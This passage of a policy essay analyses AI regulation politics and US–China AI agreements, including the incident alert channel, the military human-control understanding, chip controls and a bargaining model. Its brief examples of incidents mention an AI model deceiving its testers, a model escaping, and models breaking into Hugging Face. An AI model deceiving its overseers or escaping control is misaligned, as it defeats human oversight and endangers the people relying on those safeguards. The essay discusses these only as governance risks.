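Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and says its voluntary steps show that it believes in the rules it proposes. These steps are some evidence of sincerity, but a company that expects a rule would also have reason to adopt it early and then ask for a law based on its own methods.

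Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule. Tests and audits cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so they favour the large one, though few small companies train models powerful enough to be covered. A mandatory wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would first affect whichever company was ahead, and followers could use the time to catch up. If Anthropic is the leader, such a rule is unlikely to protect its position. An antitrust exemption carries the greatest danger for everyone else, because companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could also find it easier to keep prices high.

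A selfish motive doesn't make a restriction useless. Some of the American officials who supported the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wanted to hold back the Soviets until American politics improved, and the treaty still limited both sides for three decades. Who writes the rules and who can punish violations matter more than motive, and the critics disagree about both. Sacks welcomed an accord under which companies police themselves, whereas Karpf wants regulators to enforce rules more aggressively and make companies liable for harm. If the worry is regulatory capture, Karpf's remedy makes much more sense, because self-regulation gives the companies even more control.

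Congress has not passed any such law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a bill. President Trump could veto it, and he told reporters after the September accord that AI companies should police themselves.

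## Agreements on AI between the United States and China

No court can hold the United States and China to an agreement the way a law can bind competing companies in one country, so any limit between them depends on each side's own interest in keeping it. From 2024 to 2026 the two governments announced several understandings about AI, but none of them restricts which models either country may build.

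### What the two governments announced

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not cover other weapons, or AI that warns of a nuclear attack and recommends a response. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of how it was staffed.

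The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The statement included no date or agenda.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed the alert system for AI incidents. After Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, each government published a list of outcomes. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

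| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference in name hardly matters, but it shows that one government can announce an agreement that the other's account omits.

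### The military understanding and the missing dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a third version, which only forbids launching a "major military operation" with no human involved.

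These versions differ greatly in scope. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit, but one about launching major operations would let a general order an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

China's official account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not confirm any of these versions. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it doesn't mention armed forces, and Xi had said much the same in Washington in September. Xi may well have agreed to something more specific in private, but without a text from either government, neither can show that the other has broken its word.

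It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said it would cover sharing methods for testing models and setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had not announced a separate date. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit mentions no such meeting. Officials may have talked about AI on the sidelines, but if so they announced no results.

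### What each side gives up

The cheapest of these agreements are also the best documented.

| Understanding | What each side gives up | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | An option that neither seems to want | No published method |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Officials' time | By attending |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Some secrecy after an accident | It can see whether the other side answers, but not what it leaves out |
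| Human involvement in military action (reported November 2026) | Little or a lot, depending on the wording | No published method |

The incident channel resembles the earlier model's hotline, which each government staffs at a small cost because it expects the other to answer.

Neither government has much reason to let a machine start a war, whatever the other does, so the narrow version of the military understanding requires little of them. The broad version would require a significant military sacrifice. A ship under attack by a hundred drones may not have time for a sailor to approve each shot, and a navy that insisted on approval could lose to one that didn't. The United States evidently doesn't accept a broad rule, since it was one of the main opponents of binding rules at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

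Compliance would be hard to verify even with an agreed text. As with drones, an army could remove the human from a weapon system by changing its software. An outsider also couldn't tell whether an officer had considered an AI's recommendation or approved it without reading it. After the first AI talks, China-US Focus warned that even parallel statements by the two governments would be difficult to verify and enforce.

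The military understanding can still be useful. If both armies train officers to expect a human decision before a major attack, a system that fires by mistake is less likely to start a larger exchange. The understanding may also help officials in each country argue against colleagues who want to automate more. But these benefits depend on each government telling its own armed forces what it has agreed to, and neither has published such an instruction.

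### An alert channel without definitions

The governments have not said publicly which incidents they would report, who would answer an alert, or what the country receiving it should do next. Bessent has spoken of giving swift notice of a "serious" incident involving either country's models. "Serious" could cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, the theft of a powerful model, or a model that deceives its testers without leaving the laboratory.

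A low threshold would produce many alerts, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. A rival could also learn something about a country's research from each alert. A high threshold would exclude the early, ambiguous events that the other side is most likely to misread. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the two sides needed named points of contact, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents, so that they could establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

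The plan also leaves out companies, which run the models and will usually know about an accident before their governments do. If Washington learned of an accident as late as Australia learned of the Medicare breach, a hotline to Beijing would be useless for about three months. For the hotline to work, each government would probably have to require its companies to report serious incidents within hours. Each could pass such a law without the other's agreement.

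The September summit also produced a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua lists this separately from the AI channel. If an AI system accidentally broke into a military network, both the military and AI channels would be relevant, so it would help to decide beforehand which one to use.

### Calls that went unanswered

The two countries have had direct lines for decades, but these have often failed when needed. In May 1999, a year after the governments set up a telephone link between their presidents, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had used faulty maps. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week.

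In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would talk to them. The two defence ministries opened their own telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

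One likely reason is that Chinese officials can't speak for their government before its leaders have agreed on a position. Another is that Beijing has used silence to show anger. In 2023 its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Some Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable line would make American forces bolder near China's coast, because they would expect to resolve incidents by talking.

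The earlier model of a hotline assumed that a government gains nothing by not answering. That assumption is wrong if silence puts pressure on the other side. In that model, a working line is worth 4 a year to each government, and a government that ignores the line gets 0. A government that valued its silence in a crisis at more than 4 would not answer.

Regular meetings have a better record than emergency calls. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers discuss safety at sea, as their model. They conclude that such talks last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A 20-month gap would be a serious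 weakness in a dialogue about AI because the technology changes so fast.

An AI alert could still work better than the calls of 1999 and 2001. An American official who only needs to report that a model has escaped can send a written message, which officials in Beijing can read before they have agreed on a position. But they have to believe it. Many Chinese people, including officials, did not accept that the Belgrade bombing was an accident. A government would be more likely to be believed about a major incident if it had shared some technical evidence in calmer times and reported minor incidents honestly.

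### Why limits on development are harder

A limit on how fast each country develops AI would affect them unequally because the United States is ahead. If both stopped at today's level, China would be accepting second place. The naval treaty of 1922 had the same problem, since it let Japan keep only three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. Japan accepted the ratio but came to resent it, demanded equality in the 1930s, and left the treaty when the other two refused.

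American officials openly want to stay ahead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay in favour of slowing down that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. A Chinese official who read Amodei's essay could reasonably conclude that even Americans who want a slowdown want it only if China stays behind.

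The United States can also slow China without an agreement, by restricting sales of the chips used to train AI. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, is the most advanced that Chinese companies can buy under licence. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Because these controls already hold China back, Washington has less reason to trade its own restraint for China's. In terms of the five conditions, it thinks it has an easier alternative to an agreement.

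Beijing therefore tends to see safety measures and chip controls as part of the same policy. Loosening the controls was among Xi's main requests in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side nevertheless kept chip controls out of that month's AI talks. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expected the controls to tighten and to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

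That seems to be happening. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about both, the controls give the United States a real but temporary advantage and weaken its bargaining position later, since it would have little to offer China in return for restraint once China makes its own chips. The controls would also complicate verification. Many proposals for checking an AI treaty depend on tracking chips, and Chinese officials would have to be persuaded that a tracking system wasn't a way to enforce export controls.

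Trump has shown little interest in limits. On September 24, hours before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Appearing with Trump later that day, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but neither leader proposed slowing down.

### Trading technology for restraint

The country leading in AI could offer to share some of its technology if the country behind agreed not to race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests partly on a similar bargain, promising civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Whether such a bargain could work for AI depends on how far ahead the leading country is, as a simple model shows.

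Suppose overtaking everyone else is worth 20. The leader offers the laggard ongoing access to its technology, which is worth 3 to the laggard and lowers the leader's own payoff by 1.5. In return, the laggard stops trying to overtake. If the laggard cheats, the leader notices and cuts off access at once, but the laggard keeps what it has already learned and has a better chance of winning than before.

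| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning with no deal | Its chance if it takes the technology and cheats | What its restraint is worth to the leader | What cheating is worth to the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 10% | 14% | 2 | 2.8 |
| Small | 40% | 50% | 8 | 10 |

When the gap is large, the laggard would accept the deal, but the leader has no reason to give up 1.5 to remove a threat worth 0.4. When the gap is small, the leader would accept, but the laggard would give up access worth 3 for a 50% chance of winning 20. Only the medium gap gives both sides a reason to make the deal and keep it.

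Offering more technology doesn't solve the problem of the small gap, because it also brings the laggard closer to winning. If each extra unit of access helped the laggard as much as the first, the leader would have to offer access worth 20 to the laggard. The leader would lose 10 by doing so and gain only 8 from the laggard's restraint.

Shared exposure to accidents helps a deal hold. If accidents in a race between near equals also caused each side an expected loss of 8, the laggard would gain only 2 by cheating and would keep the deal. Nearly equal rivals therefore need to fear the technology itself, as well as each other, before this kind of deal can work.

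The deal may also undermine itself. The laggard holds back while the leader continues, so the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to keep its side. A laggard that foresees this will want the technology before it gives anything up, or will insist that the leader slow down too.

It is unclear which row describes the United States and China. The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones, which suggests a small gap, but Chinese chipmaking is further behind. China's low demand for H200s suggests that it would place little value on technology that Washington could later withdraw. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June can only have strengthened that view.

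### Safety research that rivals could share

Sharing safety research is less risky than sharing chips or models, but some of that research could still help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They judge that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for joint work.

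Verification research develops ways to confirm facts such as how much computing a data centre has used. It does little to make models more capable, and researchers can do much of it on public models and ordinary chips. Both governments would have to trust the resulting tools. If American engineers designed a monitoring device alone, Chinese officials would suspect a backdoor, and joint design would let each side look for one. But engineers who study a device together could also learn how to defeat it, so it would need to stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

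Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for testing a model before release or reporting an accident. They describe what to do without revealing how anyone's models work. The incident channel lacks such protocols, so a common scale for classifying incidents would be a good first task for the dialogue.

Bessent's plan to share testing methods is harder to judge by these criteria. A test of whether a model obeys an instruction to shut down reveals little, but a realistic test of whether it can break into a power grid reveals a good deal about how to do so. Sharing the results would also show a rival what a government's best models can do. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these.

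An agreement between the United States and China on verification research would have value beyond its immediate results. The two governments can't accept serious limits on AI today, partly because they have no safe way to check compliance. They could work on that problem for years without promising to limit anything.

### Exposure, trade and publicity

The timing of the agreements is some evidence that shared vulnerability produced them. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the leaders agreed to talk. The United States proposed the alert system two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That same month, China's minister of state security warned publicly about American models.

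But each announcement also coincided with a summit, where leaders want something to announce. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, describes the May meeting as "a mutually useful ambiguity", which Washington used to advertise deals and Beijing used to advertise a doctrine. The AI dialogue was seventh on the list of eight outcomes from September, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs among them.

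Trade talks explain who negotiated the AI agreement and when. The September talks on AI took place within consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The same summit extended a trade truce by two months and endorsed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. It is less likely that one side made a trade concession to get the AI agreement. The obvious concession would have been looser chip controls, but the United States tightened them. The agreement also requires so little of both sides that neither would need a concession to accept it.

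A desire for publicity best explains how the military understanding became known. Bessent called the understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, which had produced no specific results on trade, and the Chinese account left it out. Publicity explains the September channel less well, at least on the American side. Trump had just told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so it was awkward for him to advertise a new arrangement with China on AI. China had more to gain from publicity, because Xi could present himself as the responsible leader while giving up little.

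The governments probably chose accidents as their subject because both are exposed to them, and they announced the channel before working out how to use it because of the summit schedule. That order isn't unusual, but officials who were seriously worried about an accident would be expected to settle the details soon. The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route and the number of teleprinters. If the AI channel still has no staff or threshold for use in mid-2027, it will look much more likely that the governments created it for publicity.

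A dispute over something else would be a better test. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026 and will have to decide what happens to the trade truce. If the truce collapses and officials keep building the channel anyway, they probably want it for its own sake. If China suspends the channel, as it suspended the maritime talks in 2022, the channel was mainly a sign of good relations and would probably fail in the kind of crisis it was meant for.
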